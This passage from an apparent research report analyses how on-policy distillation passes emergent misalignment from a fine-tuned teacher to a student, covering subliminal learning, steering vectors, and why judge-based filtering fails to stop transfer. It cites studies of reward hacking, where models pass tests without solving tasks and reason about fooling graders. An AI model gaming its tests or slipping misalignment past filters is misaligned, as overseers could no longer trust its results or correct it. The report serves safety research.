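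Suppose 2% of completions are misaligned with a log-ratio of 0.5, and the other 98% are harmless with log-ratios of about +0.1 or −0.1. Weighting the squared log-ratios by frequency, the misaligned completions contribute 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.0050 and the harmless ones contribute 0.98 × 0.1² = 0.0098. The misaligned completions then supply about 34% of the push, so filtering them all out would leave the other 66%.

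The result depends heavily on the harmless log-ratios. Suppose a teacher differs from the student only by giving misaligned answers more often, and the relative probabilities of the harmless answers stay the same. Because the teacher's probabilities must add up to one, it gives every harmless answer a slightly lower probability than the student does, by the same factor.

| Teacher | Log-ratio, misaligned (2%) | Log-ratio, harmless (98%) | Misaligned completions' share of the push |
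|---|---|---|---|
| Also prefers some harmless answers to others | +0.5 | about ±0.1 | 34% |
| Only gives misaligned answers more often | +0.5 | −0.013 | 97% |

If the teacher is of the second kind, the rare-sample account explains nearly all of the effect, apart from the slight penalty on aligned answers. The distribution-shift account requires that fine-tuning also changed which harmless answers the teacher prefers and how it words them, which seems likely. In this example, harmless completions supply more than half of the push once their typical log-ratio exceeds about 0.07. For a 200-token answer, a log-ratio of 0.1 requires the two models' probabilities for each token to differ by only about 0.7%. A developer could check the size of these differences before training by having the teacher score a few thousand of the student's harmless completions.

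### Moving toward the teacher is not the same as becoming misaligned

A push toward the teacher's weights might transfer the teacher's style or formatting habits without its misalignment. For example, suppose a model has just two weights, and fine-tuning raised both by one unit to make the teacher. On some test prompt, each unit of weight A lowers a misalignment score by 1 and each unit of weight B raises it by 2, so the teacher is one point more misaligned than the student. Now suppose the student's completions during training depend 100 times more on weight A than on weight B. The first update then changes A by 100 times as much as B. This moves the student toward the teacher, as the derivation requires, but makes the student less misaligned.

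In general, let $a$ be the direction in weight space that raises misalignment on a test prompt. One step changes misalignment on that prompt by an amount proportional to

$$a^\top F\delta \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_s}\big[R(x)\; a^\top g(x)\big].$$

A completion contributes only if its direction $g(x)$ overlaps with $a$. The contribution is no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by measuring the loss used to train the teacher, for which $a$ and $\delta$ point the same way.

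Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) analyse this overlap in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The student learns only from outputs unrelated to digits, which can affect its digit predictions only through the layers they share. Transfer therefore requires the gradients from the unrelated outputs to overlap with those from the digit task in the shared layers. According to their analysis, highly structured inputs can produce gradients almost at right angles to those of the task, so that nothing transfers, while random noise reaches all the shared features. Something similar could explain why mathematics problems passed on much less misalignment than broad prompts did in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

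If training continues for many steps in the two-weight example, weight A soon reaches the teacher's value and stops changing, while weight B keeps rising. The student first becomes less misaligned, then ends up as misaligned as the teacher. Whether real training gets that far depends on how long it runs and how noisy the updates are.

### What could carry the trait

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how subliminal learning passes on traits. These can all be true, since they describe different parts of the process: the text, the model's activations and the course of training. None of the experiments below used on-policy distillation.

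**Divergence tokens.** Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to a small number of positions in the training text. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, these are the positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. An earlier explanation held that certain number tokens are entangled with certain animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one raises the other. But when Schrodi and colleagues trained students without the entangled tokens, the trait still transferred. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) list masking the divergence tokens as a known defence, but note that it requires knowing the trait. They add that transferred traits are fragile and can disappear when the system prompt changes between training and evaluation.

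In OPD, the loss would automatically give such positions more weight. Near the starting point, each token contributes its squared log-ratio to the push, so a token with a log-ratio of 1 counts as much as 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1. Some of these tokens might not be subliminal. If a sensible answer reaches a point where the teacher would have turned toward revenge, the student's sensible word gets a negative reward, which makes the harmful alternative more probable even though it never appears in the text.

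A **steering vector** is a direction in a model's internal activations. Adding it while the model runs shifts the model's behaviour toward some trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that a teacher with a trait behaves much like the original model with such a vector added, and that the student learns a similar vector.

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and the teacher writes number sequences. A student then trains on 10,000 of them. The researchers compute a teacher vector, the average change in activations that the system prompt causes, and a student vector, the average change that fine-tuning causes. During training the student's change in activations aligned more and more closely with the teacher vector, while students trained on ordinary number sequences stayed at a cosine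 similarity of about 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle.)

When the researchers removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing, the sequences almost entirely stopped transmitting the trait. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Across 16 animals, the traits that steering with a vector could produce in the original model tended to be the ones that transferred (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither steering nor training had an effect.

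This carrier suits misalignment well if misalignment is also roughly a direction in activation space, and Askin and colleagues cite several studies that link emergent misalignment to such directions. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the teachers had system prompts instead of altered weights (a fine-tuned teacher gave similar results), and the vectors don't account for the whole effect. Transfer also failed when all the student's weights were trained, and when training used plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. The researchers attribute the second failure to a few adapter weights whose very large gradients dominate the rest. So in language models the effect appeared with an optimiser that Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover, but not with the one it does. Other researchers report success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning,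 but the team could not replicate this. Askin and colleagues trained their students with low-rank adapters and AdamW, conditions that favour transfer.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show how a student could recover such a vector even if its first update points elsewhere. They made a teacher that favours one of five animals by adding a known vector to Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B, then trained a student to learn the vector from the teacher's number sequences. The student's first gradient aligned poorly with the true vector because the Fisher matrix distorted it. After many steps, a student that received the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences. A student that received only the sampled tokens recovered it much less accurately, even from tens of thousands of sequences. With 500 sequences, this second student's error was lowest after 100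 updates and then grew, because further training amplified the noise in the sampled tokens.

OPD should suffer less from this noise than SFT does, although this is an inference that Chen and colleagues did not test. In SFT, every sampled token gets its full weight in the update even when the student already matches the teacher, and the errors cancel only on average. In OPD, the log-ratio multiplies each token's update, so the noise shrinks as the models get closer and vanishes when they agree. OPD also draws fresh completions throughout training, which should help because Chen and colleagues found that repeated sampling from 500 fixed prompts reduced noise as much as adding new prompts did. Lower noise may partly explain why Askin and colleagues' Llama students became more misaligned under OPD (67.2%) than under SFT (57.6%). They suggest instead that the teacher's guidance works better on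 text the student is likely to write.

**Gradient alignment over many steps.** *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* tests whether the one-step argument holds over a full training run. The teacher is a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training doesn't use. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55.28% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

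At each step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed toward better classification, accuracy fell to 10.14%, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This small overlap therefore produced nearly all of the student's gain in accuracy. A milder defence, which held the student's spare outputs near their original values early in training, delayed the transfer but left accuracy at 48.97%.

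This is the clearest causal evidence that a weak overlap can add up over thousands of examples, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly describes transfer under SFT as drift that accumulates along a trait direction. But the network is tiny compared with language models, and the trait is a skill. A 14-billion-parameter student that samples its own text might behave quite differently.

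### What the account predicts

**Misalignment should still transfer after filtering.** Each harmless completion adds a squared term to the push, and squares are never negative, so removing the misaligned completions weakens the push without reversing it. This isn't guaranteed with SFT, which makes every remaining completion more probable, including those to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, students trained with filtering became as misaligned as those trained without it.

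**If distillation shifts the whole distribution, misalignment should spread even through prompts that leave no room for harm.** It did to some extent in the OPD runs on mathematics problems. In a related off-policy experiment, Askin and colleagues ruled out the possibility that bad remarks had slipped into the text. They gave Llama students the teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions that come with the problems, so neither model wrote any of the training text. The average EM rate still rose from 6.7% to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. The rare-sample account doesn't obviously explain this. However, off-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, including harmful continuations, and sampled-token OPD doesn't. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to OPD in that respect, because its students acquire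 traits from a judge's scores on their own outputs.

**The student should inherit the teacher's pattern of misalignment, whichever model writes the text.** Askin and colleagues tested this with off-policy distillation on Qwen3-14B. They used one teacher that had learned to give bad medical tutoring and another that had learned to write bad summaries about sport. Each teacher scored its own text and the other's.

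| Teacher that scores | Model that wrote the text | EM rate, medical tutoring | EM rate, sports summaries | Average of four evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 16.4% |

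The results depended heavily on the teacher and hardly at all on who wrote the answers. This fits the distribution-shift account but is at most weak evidence against the rare-sample account. The rewards in that account also come from the teacher, and a teacher that gives bad tutoring would reward bad tutoring most strongly.

**Transfer should weaken when the base models differ.** If the teacher and student started from different weights, most of the log-ratio reflects the difference between their base models rather than the teacher's misalignment, and no small $\delta$ leads from the student to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student can trace the teacher's outputs back to the right bias only if both models share the structures that connect those outputs to the bias. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano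 teacher affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both descend from the same checkpoint. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

If harmless completions push the student toward misalignment, they do so from the first batch, so misalignment should start to grow even before the student writes anything bad. A student with a very low initial rate of bad answers should therefore change almost as fast as one with a higher rate. In the digit experiment, the overlap between gradients was largest early in training, which is also evidence against a slow start.

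Finally, students that train on very different harmless prompts with the same teacher should all change in a common direction. Egan and colleagues' defence relies on this. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on several unrelated tasks, all with data from one teacher, and looked for the direction that the weight changes shared most consistently. That direction corresponded closely to the teacher's favourite animal, although the method used no information about the trait. However, they trained their students with SFT, and nobody has shown that OPD from a misaligned teacher leaves such a direction.

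### What would refute the account

A broad shift toward the teacher could describe almost any result, because OPD is designed to move the student that way. Even if a student learned everything from a handful of misaligned samples, its distribution would still have shifted under the teacher's guidance. The explanation becomes testable if we specify which completions cause the misalignment. A reasonable version is that most of the rise in misalignment on new prompts comes from updates on completions that an accurate judge would call harmless.

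This version would be false if a filter that caught every misaligned completion left the student nearly as aligned as it was before distillation. It would be very doubtful if the teacher gave almost the same log-ratio to every harmless completion, as in the second row of the table of log-ratios above. If a control teacher, fine-tuned equally far on harmless data, made students just as misaligned, the cause would be a general erosion of safety training rather than the teacher's misalignment.

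Askin and colleagues say that the training data act as a gate, which controls how much misalignment gets through. Without a way to predict how far the gate is open, the account can explain strong transfer as a shift and weak transfer as a closed gate, so neither result would count against it. The formula for $a^\top F\delta$ offers a way to make that prediction. Before training, a researcher could compute the average of $R(x)\,a^\top g(x)$ over the student's harmless completions for several sets of prompts, and then check whether the sets with the largest averages pass on the most misalignment. The measurement would have to be very precise, because in the digit experiment a cosine similarity below 0.01 was enough to transfer the skill.

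## What does removing misaligned completions before training show?

When Askin and colleagues removed misaligned completions before training, their students became just as misaligned as students trained on all their completions. This is the main evidence for the distribution-shift account. But the filter leaves part of the teacher's signal in place, and that part can also make misaligned answers more common.

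### The filtered runs

In filtered OPD, the student samples completions as usual. Before each update, a judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scores each completion from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and only those that score above 60 on both are used. The filter is stricter than the evaluations, which count an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30. Between 80% and 85% of completions pass. The table gives average EM rates after three passes through the prompts.

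| Student | Unfiltered OPD | Filtered OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Averaged over the three models, the rate is 36.8% without the filter and 37.0% with it. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The unfiltered rates are about two percentage points lower here than in the main experiments, probably because all these runs used one learning rate, while the main experiments used the best of several for each method.

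With or without the filter, misalignment spread more readily to new subjects, such as from medical to financial advice, than to new tasks, such as from advice to summaries.

Askin and colleagues conclude that OPD is "not driven solely by reinforcing rare explicit misalignment" and attribute the result instead to a broader shift toward the teacher. "Solely" leaves open the possibility that rewarded bad answers cause much of the effect in ordinary OPD, while "instead" suggests that they don't. The experiment supports the weaker claim. If the judge caught every explicitly misaligned completion, a student can become just as misaligned without training on any of them, so they aren't necessary for the full effect. The experiment doesn't show how much they contribute when they are left in.

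### What the filter removes and what it lets through

The hypothesis concerns rare misaligned completions, but a filter that rejects 15–20% of a student's output removes something fairly common. With 1,200 completions per pass, it would reject 180 to 240, or more than one per batch of eight on average. Before training, the Llama student's misalignment rate averaged 6.7% across four evaluations. At that rate, it would write only about 80 misaligned completions per pass.

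Many of the rejected completions are therefore probably not misaligned by the evaluations' definition. Some may have middling alignment scores, between 30 and 60. Others may be incoherent, or look incoherent because the length limit cut them off mid-sentence. The judge also gives clear refusals a special label instead of a score. Askin and colleagues discarded answers with this label when they built their dataset of good and bad answers, and if the filter does the same, it removes some of the safest completions. In one respect the broad filter strengthens the result, because the students became misaligned even without many of the borderline answers.

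The 80–85% pass rate is also hard to reconcile with the students' final behavior. By the end of training, they gave misaligned answers about 34–40% of the time in the evaluations. If they had done the same on the training prompts, the stricter filter would have rejected more than a third of their completions in the last updates. The 80–85% range could be an average over a run in which the pass rate fell a lot, or it could describe only the early part of the run. The students could also have stayed fairly well behaved on the training prompts while becoming misaligned on others.

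A falling pass rate would mean that misaligned answers became common on the training prompts even though the filter kept removing them. A steady pass rate would mean that misalignment spread to other prompts without first becoming common on the training prompts, which would be strong evidence against the feedback loop in the rare-sample account. Askin and colleagues give a single range for pass rates, which doesn't show whether the rate fell or stayed steady.

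#### How reliable is the judge?

Askin and colleagues checked the judge against a human annotator, who labelled 400 answers from their evaluations. The judge agreed with the annotator on 92% of the answers giving advice, 88% of the summaries, 96% of the tutoring answers and 92% of the critiques. They also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score a sample of answers, and its alignment scores correlated well with the judge's (0.87).

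This is good agreement, but it was measured on a somewhat different task. The human check used answers to medical, financial and sports prompts, for which the judge had instructions specific to each subject and task, with examples. The training prompts cover 29 subjects, and the judge normally uses one general set of instructions for them. The judge might pass a summary that leaves out a warning when using the general instructions, but fail it when using the specific ones. When Askin and colleagues built their dataset, their usual threshold of 30 missed some misaligned summaries that had dropped important caveats, so they raised it to 40 for that task.

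An overall agreement rate also doesn't show how many misaligned answers get through. If 7% of answers are misaligned, a judge that passed every answer would still agree with a human 93% of the time. The filter's higher threshold should catch many borderline cases, but assessing the filter requires knowing what share of misaligned completions score above 60.

An answer can also be mildly bad and still pass the filter. Suppose two answers to the prompt about the unwanted husband score 65 and 95, with the lower score going to the one that recommends leaving a little too quickly. A misaligned teacher may well prefer the lower-scoring answer, and OPD would then reward it. The student could drift toward answers that are just good enough to pass, and so become worse on other prompts. The filtered runs don't rule out this milder form of the rare-sample account, in which OPD rewards slightly bad answers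 instead of explicitly misaligned ones.

#### Length limits and missing prompts

The students write at most 256 tokens per answer in training and 600 in the evaluations. An answer that turns harmful at token 300 can therefore count as misaligned in an evaluation, but the harmful part would never appear in training, with or without the filter. OPD scores the same 256 tokens that the judge reads, so the limit doesn't let the student train on explicitly bad text that the judge hasn't read. A teacher could still reward an opening that often leads to harm later. For example, an answer may confidently tell someone that they know their own body best, which may be harmless at token 250, and then give dangerous medical advice by token 350.

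The way Askin and colleagues matched their training methods may also have narrowed the difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs. For SFT and off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote five answers to each prompt, and a judge removed the bad ones. In OPD, the student then wrote as many answers to each prompt as the teacher had left. The student therefore got little practice on prompts that the teacher had answered mostly badly, which are probably the ones where the student would most often have written something misaligned and earned a large reward. So even when the student's answers weren't filtered, it had fewer chances to earn such rewards than the full set of prompts would have given it.

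### The penalty on aligned answers

A more basic problem is that even a perfect filter would delete the rewards on misaligned answers but keep the penalties on aligned ones. The calculations below are original to this report, not results from the papers.

In the earlier example, the student gives the misaligned one of two possible answers 1% of the time, and the teacher gives it 50% of the time. The misaligned answer gets a reward of +3.91 and the aligned answer gets −0.68. If a filter removes every misaligned answer, the student trains only on aligned answers, all with the negative reward. Every update then makes the aligned answer less probable and therefore the misaligned one more probable, although the student never trains on a misaligned answer.

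To see how strong this effect is, let $p$ be the student's probability of the misaligned answer, and let $R_m$ and $R_a$ be the rewards of the misaligned and aligned answers. In a softmax model, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities, a small increase in the misaligned answer's logit changes the log-probability of that answer at a rate of $1-p$, and that of the aligned answer at a rate of $-p$. The average push on the logit is therefore

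$$\underbrace{p\,(1-p)\,R_m}_{\text{from misaligned answers}} \;-\; \underbrace{p\,(1-p)\,R_a}_{\text{from aligned answers}}.$$

At the start, the push is 0.0387 + 0.0068, or 0.0455. The filter removes only the 0.0387 from misaligned answers, which leaves 0.0068, about 15% of the original push. The next table shows how this comparison changes as the student becomes more misaligned, with both figures divided by the full number of sampled answers.

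| Student's misaligned share | Push without filter | Push with perfect filter | Filtered push as a share of unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0455 | 0.0068 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.198 | 0.053 | 27% |
| 25% | 0.206 | 0.076 | 37% |
| 40% | 0.097 | 0.044 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | – |

Both pushes reach zero only when the student matches the teacher at 50%. The filtered student gets there more slowly, needing nearly five times as many updates to go from 1% to 40% under ordinary gradient descent with very small steps.

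The filter has even less effect at rates closer to those in the actual experiments. In one set of evaluations, the Llama student started at an average EM rate of 6.7%, and its teachers averaged 83.3%. If these rates held on the training prompts, aligned answers would get a reward of −1.72 and misaligned ones +2.52. With the filter, the initial push would be 41% as strong as without it, and the student would need only about twice as many updates to reach 40%.

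An imperfect filter would close more of the gap. If the judge in the original example misses one misaligned answer in ten, the rewards on those missed answers add 0.0039 to the push, raising it to 0.0106, or 23% of its unfiltered strength. A few misses have a large effect because misaligned answers are so strongly rewarded in this example.

Because of the factor $p$, the penalty can only shift probability to misaligned answers that the student already has some chance of giving. This may be why the teacher in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* couldn't make a student write in Spanish by scoring the student's own text.

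By the definitions used here, this effect belongs to the distribution-shift account, since it works through the teacher's scores on harmless answers. But it is much simpler than subliminal learning. It only requires the teacher to assign good answers a lower probability than the student does. The harmless text doesn't need to contain any trace of the teacher's misalignment, and the two models don't need to share a starting point. So even if the filter removed every misaligned completion, the students' misalignment wouldn't by itself show that the harmless text carried a hidden signal.

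### Why a constant in the reward starts to matter

In ordinary OPD, subtracting the average reward or any other constant leaves the average update unchanged, because reinforcing all of the student's possible answers equally can't make them all more probable. Once a filter removes some answers, subtracting a constant does change the average update.

Let $K$ be the probability that a completion passes the filter, $g(x)$ the direction in weight space that makes completion $x$ more probable, and $\bar R$ the average reward of the completions that pass. The average update on those completions is

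$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\big[R(x)\,g(x)\big] \;=\; \bar R\;\nabla_\theta \log K \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{kept}}\big(R(x),\,g(x)\big).$$

The term with $\bar R$ changes how often the student's answers pass the filter. If the average reward is negative, the student writes more answers that the filter removes. The covariance term depends on how rewards differ among the kept answers. If the teacher's rewards are higher for some harmless answers than for others, this term moves the student toward those answers.

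Subtracting the average reward of the kept answers removes the $\bar R$ term and leaves the covariance. Subtracting any other constant changes the size of the $\bar R$ term and can change where training ends. The table shows this for the student at 1% and the teacher at 50%, with a perfect filter. Without a filter, all four versions would give the same average push of 0.0455.

| Reward used in the update | Filtered push at the start | Misaligned share at the end |
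|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.0068 | 50% |
| Log-ratio minus 1 | 0.0167 | 82% |
| Log-ratio minus the average over all answers, taken before filtering | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Log-ratio minus the average over kept answers | 0 | 1% |

The 1 being subtracted comes from differentiating the OPD loss. Askin and colleagues show it in their appendix, then drop it because its effect on the gradient averages to zero, which is correct for unfiltered OPD. In a filtered run, keeping the constant would push the student in this example well past the teacher, to 82%.

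The effect of the filter therefore depends on a detail of the training code. The gradient in the appendix uses the plain log-ratio, and the appendix describes the practical method as "a token-level Monte Carlo estimator" of that gradient. Read literally, this matches the first row of the table, where the penalty on aligned answers remains. But the description also fits code that subtracts an average, which is a common addition. The filtered students were not noticeably more misaligned than the unfiltered ones, which makes it less likely that the code kept the extra 1, though three passes might have been too few for the difference to appear.

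If the code subtracted the average over kept answers, the experiment would be much stronger evidence for a hidden signal in harmless text. That subtraction would remove the penalty, so the misalignment would have to come from differences among the kept answers or from misaligned answers the judge missed. If the code used the plain log-ratio, the penalty could explain at least part of the result.

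The average reward is also negative for a reason that has nothing to do with misalignment. It equals

$$\bar R \;=\; \ln\frac{K_T}{K} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_s(\cdot \mid \text{kept}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid \text{kept})\big),$$

where $K_T$ is the probability that the teacher's own completions would pass the filter. The KL divergence is positive whenever the teacher would word its good answers differently. Even a perfectly well-behaved teacher could therefore give the kept answers a negative average reward, and a filter would turn this into a push toward rejected answers. Suppose the teacher in the example is misaligned only 1% of the time, like the student, but its wording differs by a KL divergence of 2 on both kinds of answer. Without a filter, the student's misaligned share would have no tendency to change. With one, there would be a push of 0.0198 toward misaligned answers, nearly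 three times the 0.0068 that the misaligned teacher produced.

This figure assumes that the reward for the whole completion multiplies every token's update. In token-by-token training, the push would probably be much smaller, because a difference in wording matters only if it affects the tokens that decide whether an answer passes the filter. Still, the figure shows why a filtered run with a harmless teacher would be a useful comparison.

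*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes a filter that would avoid the penalty. The filter is meant for tasks with right and wrong answers, and it uses both the teacher's total score for a completion and whether the answer is correct. It keeps a correct completion only if the update would encourage it, and an incorrect one only if the update would discourage it. It needs no extra samples from the student and works even with a single completion per prompt.

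If we replace "correct" with "aligned", this filter would reject both kinds of answer in the two-answer example. The misaligned answer has a positive reward and the aligned one a negative reward, so both would push the student toward misalignment. With both rejected, the student would stay at 1%. With many possible answers, some aligned ones would have positive rewards and pass the filter, and they could still move the student toward the teacher in other ways.

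### Equal end points and different speeds

In the two-answer example, most of the push toward the teacher's rate of misaligned answers comes, at the start of unfiltered training, from the misaligned answers themselves. Removing them slows the student, but it still reaches the same rate. The equal rates in Askin and colleagues' experiment are therefore weak evidence about what causes misalignment in ordinary OPD.

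The speed at which students become misaligned would be better evidence. If misalignment comes mostly from rewards on misaligned samples, filtering those samples out should slow it, especially at the beginning. If it comes mostly from scores on harmless answers, the filtered and unfiltered students should become misaligned at nearly the same pace. However, Askin and colleagues compared the two after three passes, when misalignment had levelled off, and they report rates after each pass only for unfiltered runs.

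The unfiltered Qwen students' average EM rate rose from 34.0% after the first pass to 39.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third, almost the same as the Llama rates given earlier. If the filter had halved the speed, as in the calculation with Llama's rates, three filtered passes would correspond to about one and a half unfiltered ones. The filtered Llama students should then have ended up perhaps two to seven points behind the unfiltered ones, but they were 0.3 points ahead.

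That seems to count against the idea that misaligned samples matter most, but a filter could remove most of the push toward misalignment without slowing the student nearly as much as the calculation suggests. In the main experiments, the final misalignment rates were largely the same for learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003, a thirtyfold range, so a student whose updates are half as strong could also reach about the same rate in three passes. AdamW also rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which partly makes up for gradients that are weaker but steady.

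Askin and colleagues' SFT runs provide some evidence that misalignment can pass to a student without the penalty. The teacher wrote the completions, and the judge kept only those that scored at least 60 for alignment and coherence. SFT makes every completion in its data more probable and penalises none. In the two-answer example, training only on aligned answers would lower the student's misaligned share from 1% toward zero. But the actual students had average EM rates of 29.8% for Llama, 27.1% for Qwen and 26.3% for OLMo.

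So text that passes the filter can spread misalignment without any penalty on good answers, at least when a misaligned teacher wrote it. This makes it more plausible that harmless completions also account for some of the effect in OPD. The comparison isn't exact, because in OPD the student writes the text and only the scores carry any trace of the teacher. The teacher's text was also harder to filter. If half of 1,200 completions were misaligned and the judge missed 5% of those, 30 bad answers would remain, nearly one in twenty of the completions that passed.

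Cloud and colleagues tested more directly whether leaks of this kind explain subliminal learning. Language models prompted to look for a hidden trait in the training data could not reliably detect it, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers kept only correct answers with aligned reasoning. Students trained on this text became misaligned, while students trained on text from control models did not. These results also concern teacher-written text, but they suggest that a better judge would not necessarily have made filtering work.

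### Two other cases where filtering failed

Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests but does nothing else correctly, offers a comparison outside distillation. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied it in 2025 in the production training pipelines mentioned earlier. According to Askin and colleagues' summary, filtering out the hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed.

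This supports the general point that episodes that aren't visibly bad may matter too. It is weaker evidence about OPD, because the original rewards came from a grader, whereas OPD uses a teacher's probability for every token. An episode without a successful hack may still contain signs of the same tendency, such as reasoning about how to fool the grader. Filtering could therefore fail even without an effect like the penalty on aligned answers.

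A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an August 2025 LessWrong post, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout gave a model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to hack. They sampled ten solutions per problem and selected only ones that were not hacks. They then trained the model on these solutions without the prompt that encouraged hacking, a procedure they call re-contextualization. The trained model hacked more often, even on problems like those in its training data.

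The dataset had only 146 solutions, so one of the researchers could check many of them by hand. She searched for suspicious words such as "test" and "incorrect", found two or three hacks that the judge model had missed, and removed them before training. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, in which the model picked one of two solutions and no judge was needed. Missed hacks are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

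The solutions were clean, but the reasoning behind them often was not. About half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Because the filter had checked only the solutions, training made this reasoning more likely along with them. One reader suggested training on the solutions alone, or on rewritten reasoning, and the researcher agreed that both would be valuable experiments.

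Results with other models suggest that most of this was not subliminal learning. The researchers trained several OpenAI models on clean solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before training. In every model, hacking ended up higher than after ordinary training, in which the prompt encouraging hacks stayed in place. A signal that depended on a shared starting point should not have reached all of these models. The researchers guessed, but did not show, that halving the number of traces that mention tests would weaken the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the others.

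The decrease in the GPT-4.1 models suggests that SFT on clean examples can improve a model that often behaves badly, even if the examples contain some bad reasoning. Filtered OPD does not correct the model in this way when the teacher penalises the clean answers.

The context in which a model writes its answers can also encourage good behaviour. In later work, Azarbal and colleagues had a model write completions under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then reinforced those completions under prompts that tolerate it more. They wanted the good behaviour to carry over to situations that would allow bad behaviour.

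The judge missed two or three hacks in about 150 solutions, or 1–2%. If the same share of the completions that passed Askin and colleagues' filter were misaligned, a student with about 1,000 accepted completions per pass would still train on 10 to 20 misaligned ones. That is about as many as a student that gives misaligned answers 1% of the time would write in an entire unfiltered pass. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks and judges were different, but Askin and colleagues could check it by having people read a few hundred of the completions that passed.

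## What do experiments with other traits, rewards and skills add?

A filter for misaligned answers depends on a judge's opinion, so it may always miss some bad answers. Checking whether a text mentions a particular animal, such as bears, is much easier. Two recent papers study how a preference for an animal spreads when the student writes its own training text, and several others study a related question about reasoning skills. None of them measures emergent misalignment, so their relevance to it depends on how closely their training resembles OPD.

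### A preference learned from ordinary web text

The experiments closest to OPD are in Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They use small base models, which continue text but haven't been trained as chat assistants. The main one, Pythia-160M, has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as Askin and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B.

The teacher is a base model fine-tuned on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love some animal, such as bears. For example, a document about smart-home sensors mentions that bears inspired their rounded shape. The student is a fresh copy of a base model. It gets the first 64 tokens of an ordinary web page, encyclopedia article or similar text and writes a continuation. A filter removes any prompt or continuation that contains the animal's name or associated words. The teacher scores the remaining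 continuations, and the student minimises the full-vocabulary reverse KL. Control students train in the same way with a placebo teacher, whose synthetic documents don't mention animals.

The researchers then gave each student 50 unfinished sentences, such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the", and measured the probability of the animal's name coming next. The untrained Pythia-160M gives "bear" a probability of 0.1%, while its teachers with the bear preference average 28%.

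After 5,024 samples, every student gave its target animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. With 20,000 to 60,000 samples, the median gains peaked at 16 to 43 points. The students and controls also got worse at predicting ordinary text, by about the same amount.

Much of the gain therefore came early. This fits the distribution-shift account, since if that account is right, a trait should start to spread with the first batch. But the first measurement came after 157 updates, so a short delay at the start would not show up.

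The students also needed little variety in their training text. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 produced with the same number of updates. If almost any few hundred texts will do, the trait can't depend on a few unusual ones. However, this test used real web text instead of the student's samples, and forward KL instead of reverse KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports that reasoning performance under forward KL hardly depends on where the text comes from, while reverse KL works better on text from the student, so the 90% figure might be different for OPD.

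In another comparison, Tang, Anand and Paulo trained students on either real text or the students' own samples, using each of the two divergences. In all four combinations, every student came to prefer bears more than its control did. This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require a feedback loop through the student's own samples. Askin and colleagues found a similar result for misalignment in off-policy runs on reference solutions.

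### Trait words that the student never writes

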